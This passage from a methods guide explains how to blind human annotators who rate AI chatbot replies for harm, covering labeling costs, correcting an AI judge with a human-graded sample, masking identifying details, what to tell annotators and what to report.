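The cost of a second independent label depends mostly on how long the items are. GDPval's experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess a piece of work, at an estimated cost of $86. One extra label for each of the 220 tasks would take about 400 hours and cost nearly $19,000 for a single model. Short exchanges cost far less to label. Weilnhammer and colleagues paid doctors $65 for a session in which they typically rated 16 exchanges in 22 minutes, or about $4 per rating.

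When expert time is scarce, a team can use the full procedure on only a random sample. *EnterpriseVal* (2026) proposes having an AI judge score every item and at least two blinded people grade a random subset, then using the difference between the human and AI scores on that subset to correct the judge's average. Suppose the judge marks 12% of 1,000 replies harmful. In a random sample of 100 replies, annotators mark 15 harmful and the judge marks 11, so the corrected rate is 12 + 4 = 16%. This only estimates what the annotators would have said about all 1,000 replies. If they are biased against a developer, the corrected rate will be biased too, so blinding those few annotators becomes more important.

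Someone who won't label the same items also has to build the masked files. Two people can prepare each other's cases, as in a small forensic laboratory, but they will probably both know what the project hopes to find. In several of these studies, an author was one of the annotators. The project lead labeled outputs for *Dead text or binding clause?*, and to compensate, the team recruited an outside annotator and set the rules for settling disagreements before labeling began, which is a sensible minimum.

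Masking can also remove information that people need. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) tested AI models on 286 questions about clinical outcomes. When the researchers replaced the names of genes, diseases and sources with meaningless codes but kept all the numbers, accuracy fell from 78% to 53%, about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. The models may have been recalling answers they associated with the names, or they may have needed the names to interpret the numbers. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't test people. Still, if a coordinator replaces a drug's name with "Drug 7", annotators can't use what they know about the drug. Calling it "a medicine that prevents seizures" lets them use more of that knowledge, at whichever stage they are meant to learn what the drug does.

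Blinding must never delay help for someone in danger. A staff member who can see the whole record should deal with urgent conversations immediately, and annotators can label a copy later. That staff member shouldn't label or adjudicate the same case. Annotators also need a way to raise an alarm at any stage, since they may be the first to notice a risk. If the team has to decide within hours whether to withdraw a model, it can act on an unblinded judgment and have blinded annotators review the evidence afterwards.

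### What annotators should know about the project

Annotators have good reasons to want to know whom they work for and how their labels will be used. Someone might refuse to help a particular company, to train a system that could replace their colleagues, or to read about self-harm. They can only refuse if they know beforehand, so a team shouldn't wait until the end to reveal the client's name.

Weilnhammer and colleagues state that their study was part of Microsoft's standard product development and didn't count as human subjects research. The doctors' instructions described safe and unsafe behavior and gave worked examples. The paper's summary of those instructions doesn't mention whether the doctors knew of Microsoft's role, though they may well have.

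A team can tell annotators about the project and still hide facts about each item. A notice for the medication project might read: "You will read replies from several chatbots, including one made by the company paying for this work. Your labels will help the company decide whether to release a new version. Some conversations involve real people and some are distressing. We won't tell you which chatbot wrote a reply, and we will tell you some facts about the user only after your first answer."

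This works only if the batch mixes replies from the client's chatbot with replies from others. If every reply comes from the client's chatbot, naming the client reveals the source of every item, and the team should either add replies from other chatbots or report that the annotators knew the source. Even in a mixed batch, some annotators may rate every reply leniently to please the client, which would lower the share marked harmful.

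The team can tell annotators that their labels will compare two versions of a chatbot without saying which version the team expects to do worse. It can share its prediction and the results after the annotators finish their last batch. Sharing these sooner could help annotators recognize the versions in the next batch.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to judge what the blinding could have achieved. The methods section should cover:

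- **Who saw what, and when.** This includes adjudicators and analysts, any authors among the annotators, and what everyone knew about the client and the hypothesis. Weilnhammer and colleagues list exactly what they hid from the 27 doctors, but the same section doesn't say whether the author who scored whole conversations also worked blind.
- **How the team hid it.** Deleting a field, editing the reply and telling a judge to ignore something are different protections.
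- **What leaked.** The team should report accidents, names left in replies and any guesses it collected about the source.
- **What changed after disclosure.** Readers need the first and revised labels, the number of changes in each direction and the reasons for them. They also need the agreement between annotators before anyone reconciled their labels, which Davide and Collovà give.

The medication project could report its procedure in one paragraph, as in this invented example: "Nurses labeled 400 replies from files that held only the exchange, the user's age group, the app's audience and its instructions on tone. They never saw the model, the flag, the outcome or each other's labels, and the adjudicator worked from the same files. Eleven replies named their chatbot, and we replaced the name. We asked nurses to guess which of two models had written each reply in a random tenth of the set,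 and they were right 58% of the time. For half of the replies, we revealed the user's illness after the first label, which moved 36 labels to 'harmful' and 6 away from it. For the other half, nurses labeled the replies a second time with no new information, which moved 9 labels to 'harmful' and 3 away from it. We then revealed the illness for those replies too, and our main results use the labels nurses gave once they knew the illness."
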